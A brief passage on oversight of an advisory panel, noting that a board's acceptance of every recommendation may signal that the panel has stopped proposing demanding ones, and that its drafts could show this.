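It can also be a bad sign if the board accepts every recommendation because the panel has stopped recommending anything the board would mind doing. The panel's drafts would help show whether members removed the demanding recommendations before the board saw them.
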